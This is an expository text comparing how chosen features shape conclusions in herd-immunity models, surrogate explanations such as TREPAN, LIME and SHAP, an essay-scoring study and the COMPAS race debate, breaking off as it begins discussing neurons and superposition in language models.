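The long-term value is less certain than the first-wave value. Tkachenko and colleagues derived it from contact-network studies and an assumption that short-term variation is strong, and they acknowledge that data on how long contact patterns last are limited. They also simulated an extreme case in which people have no lasting differences and their social activity changes over about 150 days. With an R0 of 2.5 and restrictions for the first 100 days, the epidemic returned in second and third waves and stopped only when total infections were close to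 the simple model's 60%.

Adding unequal contact to the simple model lowered the threshold, and then letting the contact rates change raised it again. Both changes were de-idealisations. A model can therefore become more realistic in one respect and give a worse answer, if a feature still missing would have pushed the result the other way.

### When immunity fades

Tkachenko and colleagues still assumed that people who recover stay immune. In the two-group example, suppose a fifth of the recovered people in each group become fully susceptible again after the epidemic reaches its threshold. Each infected person then infects 1.3 others, even if contact rates stay the same.

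Aguas and colleagues identified that there is no herd immunity threshold if recovered people keep more than 1/R0 (40% when R0 is 2.5) of their original risk of infection. Above that limit, the virus can continue to circulate even after everyone has had it. They expected the coronavirus to stay below the limit, as respiratory viruses typically do.

In mid-2020 nobody had been able to observe how long immunity lasted. *Effective immunity and second waves* (2020) therefore refitted one model with average periods of immunity from one month to 32 months. Its conclusions were explicitly conditional on the model and on the data available that June. A range like this is less convenient for a government than a single figure, but it shows that the duration of immunity was unknown.

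### Comparing the forecasts with what happened

Aguas and colleagues expected all four countries to reach their thresholds between July and October 2020, and the epidemic to be mostly over by the end of the year. In England, daily deaths instead reached a new peak of slightly over 1,200 in January 2021.

That forecast failed, but we can't tell from the failure which feature was responsible. More transmissible variants of the virus had appeared by then, and winter may also have helped it to spread. In the two-group example, a 30% more transmissible variant raises the threshold from 46% to 54%. New York provides more direct evidence against very low thresholds. By the summer of 2020 about 23% of its people had antibodies, more than the 10–20% threshold proposed for European countries, and the city still had a second wave in late autumn.

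Tkachenko and colleagues used data up to early June to project what would happen in New York and Chicago if all restrictions ended on 15 June. When the model treated everyone as alike, it predicted about 35,000 further deaths in New York and 12,800 in Chicago. With a λ of 5, it predicted no second wave in either city before September, and none came. This is weak support for the second prediction, because people continued to wear masks and keep their distance, so the scenario never took place. Second waves arrived in both cities in late autumn. Changes in people's contacts could explain them, but the paper was published in April 2021, after those waves had arrived, so its account of them doesn't count as a successful forecast.

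### Which question each threshold answers

The simple formula is right for a campaign that vaccinates people at random, even when contact is unequal, because random vaccination leaves the same share of each group susceptible. In the two-group example, the campaign still has to make 60% of people immune, which means vaccinating 75% of the population if the vaccine cuts the risk of infection by 80%. If planners could identify the high-contact people and had a fully effective vaccine, vaccinating two thirds of that group, or a third of the population, would be enough. Aguas and colleagues stressed that their low thresholds applied to immunity from infection and not to random vaccination.

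A health minister deciding whether to lift restrictions for the summer needs to know whether immunity from recent infections will last a few months, and transient collective immunity may be enough for that. To decide whether to close the emergency hospitals permanently, the minister also needs to know how quickly contacts change and immunity fades. These models can each be correct given their assumptions and still lead to different decisions.

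Public discussion often overlooked these distinctions. *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* (2021), an article arguing against lockdowns, gave the 60% figure, rejected its assumption that everyone is alike, and cited the estimates of 43% and 10–20%. None of the models behind those figures let people move between high and low contact rates. The researchers who proposed 10–20% stressed that measures to contain transmission were still important, according to Toledo (2020), who reported the estimate for the Brazilian news service Agência FAPESP.

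## Choosing the input features of a surrogate model

Someone who wants to explain a trained neural network can fit a surrogate model to the network's outputs, but she has to choose which input features the surrogate may use. She usually has no theory of how the network works to guide that choice, whereas the epidemiologists who disagreed about herd immunity knew how a virus passes between people and could argue from that about which features to include. A bad choice can make a feature look important when the network doesn't use it.

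To build the surrogate, she chooses the features, collects or generates a set of inputs, runs each input through the network to get its output, and fits a simple model that predicts those outputs from the chosen features. Engineers also call a fast substitute for a slow simulation a "surrogate". Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* that such a substitute can be as hard to understand as the simulation itself.

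### A feature that predicts the output but does not affect it

Suppose a bank scores each applicant as 3 × x2, where x2 is income, and ignores x1, the value of the applicant's car. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and their correlation is 0.9. An outsider who wants to explain the scores has data on cars but not on incomes, so she fits a straight line that predicts the score from x1 alone.

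The slope of the best line is the covariance of x1 and the score divided by the variance of x1, which is 3 × 0.9 / 1 = 2.7. To measure fidelity she calculates R², which is 1 minus the surrogate's average squared error divided by the variance of the system's outputs. R² is 1 for a perfect surrogate and 0 for one that always predicts the average. The scores have a variance of 9 and the line accounts for 2.7² = 7.29 of it, which leaves an average squared error of 1.71, so R² is 1 − 1.71/9 = 0.81.

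Car value has no effect on the score and is only a proxy for income, although the slope suggests that a car worth one standard deviation more adds 2.7 points. If the correlation between car value and income dropped below 0.45, the outsider would do better to guess the average score every time. If it vanished, the average squared error would rise to 9 + 7.29 = 16.29 and R² would fall to −0.81.

If she obtained the income data, an ordinary regression on both features would give car value (x1) a weight of 0 and income (x2) a weight of 3. She could also find the mistake without using income as a feature, if she can submit her own applications to the system. If she sets the car value at random, independently of income, the best slope and R² are both 0. The results of a surrogate therefore depend on how she samples the inputs as well as on which features she allows.

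### Extracting a decision tree

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a method that imitates a whole network with a decision tree. A decision tree sorts each input through a series of questions, such as "Is the patient over 60?", until it reaches an answer. Algorithms that grow a tree from training examples alone have few examples left for choosing the questions near the bottom. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new inputs and using the network to label them. In the paper's experiments, it used at least 1,000 inputs to choose each question.

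TREPAN first extends the branch where it could improve the tree's fidelity most. It estimates the possible gain as reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those that the tree labels as the network does. A branch that receives 40% of inputs with 95% fidelity scores 0.02, while one that receives 10% with 70% fidelity scores 0.03, so TREPAN extends the second one first. A question in the tree can combine features, for example by asking whether at least two of three symptoms are present. Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions to keep it readable.

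TREPAN, which extracts a decision tree from a trained neural network, was tested on heart disease, congressional votes and two kinds of DNA sequence. On cases TREPAN had not used, the trees agreed with their networks 85.7% to 95.9% of the time. For heart disease, the network classified 84.5% of patients correctly, the extracted tree 81.8%, and a standard tree trained directly on the data 71.0%.

TREPAN generates an input by drawing each feature separately from its values in the training data, subject to the questions already answered on that branch. This would show that the car value in the bank example is irrelevant. But it can also combine a 30-year-old's age with an 80-year-old's medical history, and the tree may then partly describe how the network responds to patients who don't exist. Testing the tree on real cases, as Craven and Shavlik did, gives some protection, because a tree that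 fitted only the artificial patients would do badly on them.

### Explaining one prediction at a time

A tree with 15 questions is unlikely to describe a large image classifier. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) therefore fits a separate surrogate around each prediction, a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations).

The surrogate in LIME doesn't have to use the same features as the system. A text classifier may represent every word as a long list of numbers that nobody can read, so LIME uses one yes-or-no feature per word, which records whether the word is present. For images it uses superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME then deletes words or greys out patches at random, queries the system on each altered version, and fits a linear model g that minimises

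Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered version of the input, z′ is the list of features it still contains, and f(z) is the system's output. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes versions close to the original count more. D is the distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a fixed number of features before it fits the final feature weights.

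An invented example shows how much these settings can change the result. Suppose a classifier gives the review "not bad" a 0.8 probability of being positive, "bad" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.4 and an empty review 0.5. If the full review has a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty review 0.1, the best-fitting linear model (with a constant term) has coefficients of +0.54 for "not" and +0.24 for "bad". If all four versions have equal weight, the coefficients are +0.30 and 0. If the analyst treats the phrase "not bad" as a single feature, its coefficient is +0.30.

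An explanation can therefore present "bad" as mildly positive or irrelevant, or include it only as part of a phrase. None of these explanations shows that "bad" on its own lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, because a model that adds up separate word weights cannot represent one word reversing the effect of another.

Some behaviour cannot be explained by the chosen features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs as retro. The presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain this, because the sepia tone is a property of the whole picture.

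LIME can still reveal serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The word is a proxy feature, but unlike the car value in the bank example, it affected the system's output. LIME could detect this because it deleted the word and ran the classifier again.

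### How researchers have amended LIME

According to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026), LIME remains popular because it works with any model and runs faster than an exact calculation of Shapley values, the main alternative. But its explanations can change from one run to the next, since each run deletes different words. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list thirteen earlier variants, many of which change how LIME samples or weights the altered inputs. Their version replaces the linear model with a decision tree that has gradual cut-offs instead of sharp ones, so that an algorithm can adjust all the cut-offs together. They report higher fidelity on several tabular datasets, though the method takes more computation.

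Other researchers have changed the features. For text written by a large language model, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) uses whole sentences as features, because deleting fragments of words breaks the grammar and produces text unlike the model's usual input. Long documents contain so many features that the altered versions vary too widely for a local explanation, so *Focus-LIME* (2026) first uses a stand-in model to narrow the range.

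Researchers have also tried to make the altered inputs more realistic. In *LIME-LLM* (2026), a language model fills the gap left by each deleted word, and *Inpainting Insights* (2026) proposes photorealistic replacements for hidden parts of an image. These methods change what it means for a feature to be absent. Deleting "not" from "not bad" gives the classifier "bad", but if a language model fills the gap with "really", the classifier receives "really bad". The weight for "not" then depends partly on the replacement.

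### Dividing the output between features

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, raises the same problem of what should replace a missing feature. It adapts the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. In SHAP, the features are the members, and the earnings are the difference between the system's output for one input and its average output.

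To apply the rule, an analyst needs a value function v(S), the output she would expect if she knew only the features in the set S. She adds the features one at a time, notes how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. For a system with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. With two features, there are only two orders and each counts for half.

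Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one contribution per feature, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties. But the Shapley formula can be applied to any value function, and there are two main candidates. The interventional version fixes the known features and draws the others from the data as a whole. The conditional version draws the others only from cases that share the known values. (Some researchers call these versions "marginal" and "observational".)

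In the bank example, an applicant with x1 = x2 = 1 has a score of 3, while the average score is 0. If the analyst knows only x1, the interventional version draws x2 from all applicants, so the expected score is 0. The conditional version draws x2 from applicants with similar cars, whose average income is 0.9, so the expected score is 2.7.

| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
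|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 0 | 2.7 |
| x2 only | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 3 | 3 |

In the interventional version, x1 adds nothing whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 0. Income adds 3 in either order, so its value is 3. In the conditional version, x1 adds 2.7 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, which averages 1.35. Income adds 3 if it comes first and 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 if it comes second, which averages 1.65. Both pairs add up to the score of 3, so we can't tell from the total which division is better. If the two features were independent, both versions would give the same values.

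SHAP is also a surrogate method. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes Kernel SHAP, a common version, as a combination of linear LIME and Shapley values. Kernel SHAP finds the Shapley values by fitting a linear model to v(S), with weights chosen so that the result matches Shapley's formula. In the conditional case, the fit starts from 2.7 for x1 and 3 for x2, but the two numbers must add up to 3. Subtracting half of the 2.7 excess from each leaves 1.35 for x1 and 1.65 for x2.

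### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version. Because it is hard to compute, they approximated it by assuming that the features were independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional version is the right definition and warned other researchers against trying to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates.

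Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's real circumstances from the numbers entered into the algorithm. In real life, an expensive car is evidence of a high income, but if an analyst changes only the car value on the form, the score stays the same. They conclude that crediting the car with 1.35 confuses an input's effect with the information it carries about other inputs. Shapley's rule gives nothing to a member who adds nothing, but in the conditional version the car value adds information about income, so it gets a share.

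Defenders of the conditional version object that the interventional version relies on unrealistic inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes this objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* likewise argues that combining features from different cases is justified only if the features are independent, because otherwise it produces highly unrealistic inputs.

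Suppose the bank's system is changed slightly, so that it still computes 3 × x2 but adds 20 whenever x1 exceeds x2 by more than 2. Among real applicants this happens about four times in a million, so the original and changed systems almost always give the same score. But to calculate the interventional value for an applicant with x1 = 1, the analyst draws incomes from the whole population, and about 16% of them are low enough to trigger the extra 20 points. The interventional values for x1 and x2 change from 0 and 3 to about 1.57 and 1.43, while the conditional values stay at about 1.35 and 1.65.

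Supporters of the interventional version can fairly reply that the second system does respond to car value, and that a programmer checking it for faults would want to know that. But more than half of this applicant's explanation now depends on applications that the bank will almost never receive. Training does little to make a network behave sensibly on such inputs, so this problem could plausibly occur in real networks.

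In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. To illustrate being true to the model, they trained a system to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. That result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change produced by setting it to its average. The experiment still shows how the conditional ranking can mislead an applicant. In the bank example, an applicant told that her car accounted for 1.35 of her 3 points could change that entry without affecting her score.

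An applicant can't use either version to predict what would happen if she changed her real circumstances. Paying off a debt, for instance, may change several entries on the form at once. Janzing and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about how features affect one another in the real world, so anyone giving practical advice must get that knowledge elsewhere.

Chen and colleagues illustrated being true to the data with measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes plus noise. Then they trained a Lasso model, a kind of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional values. A biologist doesn't care which of several correlated genes the model kept, and conditional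 values also point her to the others. She still has to test the genes on the resulting list, because some of them will have no effect.

Even for this purpose, interventional values worked about as well as conditional ones when Chen and colleagues switched to Elastic Net, a type of regression that shares weight among correlated genes. Fitting the Elastic Net model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

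Chen and colleagues also trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, but not body mass index. Body mass index had an interventional value of zero but a nonzero conditional value, and including it in the explanation reduced the importance of the other features. Conditional values can therefore suggest that a model has access to a sensitive feature through its proxies, a concern that also arose over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. But they don't show that the model treats people differently because of that feature.

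The dispute continues, although much current software uses the interventional version. Recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used version for models built from decision trees, use it by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), while the shapr package offers a range of conditional methods. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws every missing feature independently of all the others, which makes unrealistic inputs even more common. Their preference is evidence that the variant's explanations seem plausible to people, but not that they accurately reflect the model.

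The interventional version is the better starting point for a question about the system itself, because it gives no credit to features the system never uses. The analyst should then check whether the result depends on combinations of features that never occur.

### Explaining an essay-scoring system

Hemenway and Wolfe (2026), in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, compared several ways of describing the same inputs to a surrogate. They used about 12,700 essays on each of three set tasks, written by American pupils in grades 6 and 8. Human markers had graded each essay on two traits, Expression and Conventions (grammar, mechanics and usage). For each combination of task and trait, they trained a separate scoring model based on DeBERTa, a transformer language model. The six models agreed well with the human markers.

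Hemenway and Wolfe then described every essay with 61 readable features, such as average sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and how many words neighbouring sentences share. They built four kinds of surrogate to predict the model's score, not the human grade. Three condensed the 61 features into a few numbers and fitted a linear regression to them. The fourth used all 61 features separately in a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

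| Features given to the surrogate | Range of R² across the six models |
|---|---|
| Averages of six groups chosen in advance, such as cohesion and grammar | 0.33–0.57 |
| Averages of three to ten clusters of correlated features | 0.26–0.55 |
| Up to eight factors found by statistical analysis | 0.43–0.86 |
| All 61 features separately, in a random forest | 0.81–0.95 |

The forest had the highest R² for all six models, even though Hemenway and Wolfe tested it on held-out essays and tested the other surrogates on the essays used to fit them. Its advantage may come from the 61 separate features, from its ability to represent thresholds and interactions, which a linear regression on a few averages cannot, or from both. The study did not separate these explanations. A linear regression on all 61 features would have helped to do so.

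An analyst who chose the six groups because they were the easiest to explain to a teacher would have drawn conclusions about "cohesion" or "grammar" from a surrogate that missed between 43% and 67% of the variation in the scores. Averaging the features in a group can also hide one that matters. If a score depended on only one of five uncorrelated features in a group, the group average would have an R² of only 0.2, and the analyst might dismiss the group as unimportant.

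Hemenway and Wolfe used the forest to rank individual features by their interventional SHAP values. Cohesion strength ranked first for all six models. This measure combines the overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences, so its high rank doesn't show whether the scoring models give higher scores to connected writing or just to longer essays. The SHAP values also describe the forest directly and the scoring models only indirectly. The forest's lowest R² was 0.81, and the outsider in the bank example achieved the same R² with a feature that had no effect. To find out whether cohesion affects the scores, researchers would have to change the cohesion of essays and score them again.

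Hemenway and Wolfe had listed the features that corresponded to the official marking criteria, and they calculated those features' share of the total importance of the top 15. The share was 90–95% for Expression but, more surprisingly, only 12–18% for Conventions, where cohesion and completeness again ranked high and grammar did not.

The analysis does not show that the scoring models ignore grammar, because they may have responded to errors that none of the 61 features recorded. The grammar features were crude, consisting of simple punctuation rules, some checks of subject-verb agreement and a few similar measures. Hemenway and Wolfe could not tell whether the fault lay with the scoring models, the features or their own list, and they recommend repeating the analysis with better measures of grammar, spelling and punctuation.

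## The COMPAS risk score: different features, different conclusions about race

COMPAS is a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Outsiders who study it have only the scores of real defendants and whatever public records they can find. They can't change an input and run the model again, as Hemenway and Wolfe could have done with the essay-scoring models they wanted to explain. Two groups used different features to model the same set of COMPAS scores and disagreed about whether race affects the scores.

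### What COMPAS is and which inputs it takes

Northpointe, now equivant, developed COMPAS, which stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Rodà (2025), who analyses the arguments on both sides of the dispute, describes it as a tool to help courts decide on pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Both groups used data from Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly use COMPAS to decide whether to hold people in jail before trial. Defendants receive separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new offence and of a violent one. A score of 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

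The questionnaire has 137 items. Some come from criminal records, and defendants answer others, such as how hard they find it to get a job that pays above the minimum wage. The answers feed 43 scales, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 study of a jail in New Mexico. Most of the items are not used to predict crime. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the other items concern defendants' needs.

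The company's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the violent score, in which each w is an undisclosed weight that may differ from the others:

score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

The formula does not include race. Its last three terms are subscales, each of which Northpointe calculates from several answers. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) lists 26 questions used in these subscales, so the number of inputs depends partly on whether one counts questions or subscales.

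### ProPublica's regression

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court and jail records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 of these people. It adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into the probability that a defendant's general score was medium or high instead of low. The features were race, sex, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, whether police arrested the person again within two years, and age in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45).

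In the regression, being Black has a weight of 0.477. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and is not arrested again, the weights total −1.526, which corresponds to a 17.9% probability of a higher score. For a Black man with the same features, the total is −1.049 and the probability is 25.9%. The second probability is 45% higher, and ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after it controlled for the other features. The relative difference depends on the defendants' other features. If both men have five prior offences, the probabilities are 45% and 57%, a relative difference of 26%.

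ProPublica's regression included arrests made after the assessment, which COMPAS could not have used. Including them let ProPublica compare defendants with similar later arrest records, and it was not trying to reconstruct the formula. The regression also left out features that COMPAS does use. According to *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's article, Northpointe had said that its formula includes education levels and whether a defendant has a job. If these differ by race, part of their effect will appear in the regression's weight for race.

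### Replacing the age bands with a curve

To find out how COMPAS itself depends on age, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest scores at each age. According to the formula, a criminal record or any other risk factor can only raise a score. The lowest scores at each age should therefore belong to people with no risk factors who were first arrested at their current age, and should show the effect of age alone. A curve fitted to everyone's scores could also have included the effect of answers the researchers did not have, such as those about employment, because those answers may be correlated with age.

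These lowest scores lie on a curve, but if the formula were correct, they would lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues worked with the raw score, which Northpointe converts into the score from 1 to 10. They estimated that each extra year of age lowers the raw general score by 0.056 up to the age of 33, by 0.033 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that. The raw violent score falls by 0.205 a year up to about 22, and then by 0.070 a year up to about 35.

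These estimates assume that the effect of age is simply added to the other effects, that no other input lowers the score, and that for most ages the data include someone with the lowest possible risk. Only the company could confirm these assumptions. Rudin and colleagues estimated the final curve for the general score from just 100 people.

ProPublica's bands hide much of this variation. By the estimated curve for the violent score, age contributes 0.92 more at 18 than at 24, although both ages are in the youngest band. The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both are in the middle band, but the curve for the general score is 0.34 higher at 27 than at 33. If Black defendants are also younger on average within each band, some of the effect of age will appear in ProPublica's weight for race. (In an earlier version of the paper, Rudin, Wang and Coker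 (2018) had wrongly described ProPublica's age term as a straight line.)

To test whether the scores depend on race, Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from each raw score and used four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history, age and age at first arrest, with and without race. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 in the linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 in the most accurate model. They hypothesized that, among defendants of the same age and criminal history, the scores depend only weakly on race, if at all.

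Even if this conclusion is right, Black and white defendants can still receive different scores, and race can still affect the scores through age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues repeated ProPublica's regression on slightly different data and again found a large weight for race. They disputed only what the weight showed, because a model that uses race can predict the scores well even if COMPAS does not use race.

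By the same reasoning, their own result doesn't prove that race has no influence on the scores, even if a model without race predicts them almost as well as one with race. In user studies, researchers have found that explanations can mislead people about a system when they match its outputs closely but omit a sensitive feature.

A small improvement in accuracy can also hide a noticeable difference between groups. Suppose race divided the defendants into two equal groups and was uncorrelated with the other features. The linear model's improvement from 0.573 to 0.562 would then correspond to a gap of about 0.22 between the groups' raw scores. Rudin and colleagues estimate that four years of age have the same effect for someone under 33. Whether this counts as a weak relationship with race depends on how a court uses the score. Employment, education or another feature missing from the model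 could also account for the gap.

### What Northpointe said about the curve

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe, and Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer them in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). Jackson and Mendoza objected that the researchers had mistaken an informal description in a guide for practitioners for a complete technical one, and that explaining how the model transforms its variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues answered that the guide gives an equation, and that the reply seems to confirm that COMPAS does not treat age linearly. On this point, the reply supports the reanalysis more than it weakens it.

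Northpointe's more serious point is that Rudin and colleagues measured criminal history by counting charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. The two counts can differ a great deal. One defendant in the data had 40 charges from 22 arrests. Using charges, the researchers had found that the scores depended surprisingly little on past crimes. When they recounted using arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship. Their conclusion about race comes from an analysis that holds criminal history constant, so it depends on measuring that history as COMPAS does.

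Jackson and Mendoza also noted that the tests for a remaining effect of current age always included age at first arrest. Because the two are correlated, including age at first arrest could hide that effect. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

### Matching COMPAS with two features

In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that a model with only two features predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. *Can Nonexperts Really Emulate Statistical Learning Methods?* describes how they also asked untrained people, recruited online, to predict which of 1,000 defendants drawn at random from 7,214 in Broward County would reoffend. One group read each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal record, and a second group also learned the defendant's race. Pooled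 answers were right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

equivant replied that Dressel and Farid had wrongly described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, and that they had probably developed and tested the two-feature model on the same sample, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. A model with two features has little room to overfit thousands of cases, so this is unlikely to explain the result. Testing it in other places would still be worthwhile. equivant also argued that the similar accuracy supported COMPAS, because it added to the evidence that the score predicts well.

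The result is good evidence that a court could get similar accuracy from a much simpler tool. Rudin and colleagues cite other simple models, which use age and counts of past crimes, to support the same claim. But equal accuracy does not show that COMPAS relies on the same two features, because accuracy measures how often a model's predictions match what defendants later did, not how often they match another model's predictions. Two models that are each right about 65 of 100 defendants could agree on all 100, if they are right about the same 65, or on only 30, if one is right about all 35 people whom the other gets wrong.

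Even if the two-feature model gave every defendant the same rating as COMPAS, its features could be proxies for the ones COMPAS uses, as car value was for income in the bank example. To find out what COMPAS uses, someone would have to change one answer at a time and recalculate the score. Agencies that use COMPAS may be able to do this, since Northpointe says they have full access to the variables and the scoring process. Defendants do not have this access. Glenn Rodríguez, who was denied parole because of a miscalculated score, later found the wrong entry on his form but could not show that it had affected the score.

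### Three questions about race

Determining whether COMPAS takes race as an input requires the formula or a complete list of inputs. A regression on the scores cannot settle it. equivant's *Continuing the Conversation On Bias* says that race is not a data element in the assessment, and the published formula is consistent with that. ProPublica's weight of 0.477 does not contradict it, because features correlated with race can produce such a weight on their own.

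It is harder to tell whether the score depends on race through other features. Researchers need only race and the scores to show that the groups' scores differ. ProPublica found that white defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end, while Black defendants' were spread evenly from 1 to 10. To tell whether a difference remains among people of the same age and criminal history, researchers also need exact ages and a record of past crimes counted as COMPAS counts them. To explain any remaining difference, they need the answers about work, education and drug use as well. For the general score, Rudin and colleagues had data for all four questions about criminal involvement but none of the 22 on those other subjects.

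Researchers also have to decide which features to hold constant, and this is partly a moral choice. If police arrest Black people more often for the same behaviour, comparing people with equal numbers of past arrests will hide one way race affects the score. Holding arrests constant is reasonable for testing whether COMPAS adds a disadvantage of its own, but not for measuring the total effect of race.

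The last question is whether the score's errors differ by race. This requires each defendant's race, score and later record, but none of the inputs to COMPAS. ProPublica compared 7,214 defendants and treated medium and high scores as predictions of a new offence:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
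| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows, which show that mistakes about Black defendants more often exaggerated their risk. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion of racial bias, citing the scores' "accuracy equity and predictive parity". Predictive parity means that people with the same rating reoffend at similar rates whatever their race, as they roughly do in the third row. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder from other researchers, also concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and failed to show bias.

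The disagreement is partly due to different reoffending rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. Suppose 500 people reoffend in one group of 1,000 and 400 in another. In each group, a score rates 70% of the reoffenders as high risk, and 60% of the people it rates as high risk reoffend. The score meets Northpointe's standard because that 60% is the same in both groups. It fails ProPublica's because it wrongly rates 233 of the 500 non-reoffenders in the first group as high risk (47%), but only 187 of the 600 in the second (31%).

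Rudin and colleagues found the same pattern in a rule that uses only age. If a court predicted a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else, the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flagged would be about 10 percentage points higher among Black defendants, compared with a gap of about 21 points for COMPAS. A model can therefore have different error rates by race without using race as an input, though this comparison does not show how much of the COMPAS gap comes from age.

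All these error rates use arrests as the measure of new offences, so any bias in whom the police arrest would also affect them. The exact percentages also need some caution because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in how ProPublica prepared its data on reoffending within two years. Correcting the data would make the error rates more reliable but would not determine which of them a court should try to equalise. CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, a teaching case study, treats that as a political and moral choice.

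## Choosing the internal features of a neural network

Unlike the outsiders who study COMPAS, a researcher with a neural network's weights can see every number it computes, but a list of those numbers doesn't explain how the network works. She needs to describe them with a smaller set of internal features, and she may infer different mechanisms depending on which set she chooses.

Most of this research concerns language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Each layer of such a model usually contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of units, called neurons, like those in the loan example. For each token, the MLP takes in one list of numbers and produces another. A researcher can describe this process in terms of the neurons, principal components, or features learned by a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder.

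### Single neurons

Neurons are the simplest choice because they need no extra training and are certainly part of the network. But this choice assumes that each neuron responds to one concept, and many don't. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons in language models as often polysemantic, which means that one neuron responds to many unrelated concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. For example, two neurons could represent three features, with activations of (1, 0) for a text about cats, (−0.5, 0.87) for a text in French and (−0.5, −0.87) for computer code. The first neuron would respond to all three, so no single label would describe it.

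The network can still distinguish the three features. To read a feature, it multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the results. A text about cats gives readings of 1 for cats, −0.5 for French and −0.5 for code, and replacing the negative readings with zero leaves only cats. A French text about cats produces the activations (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for cats and French both fall to about 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

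A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out. For example, two neurons could represent just two features as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons would respond to both features, although the features are at right angles and don't interfere.

### Principal components

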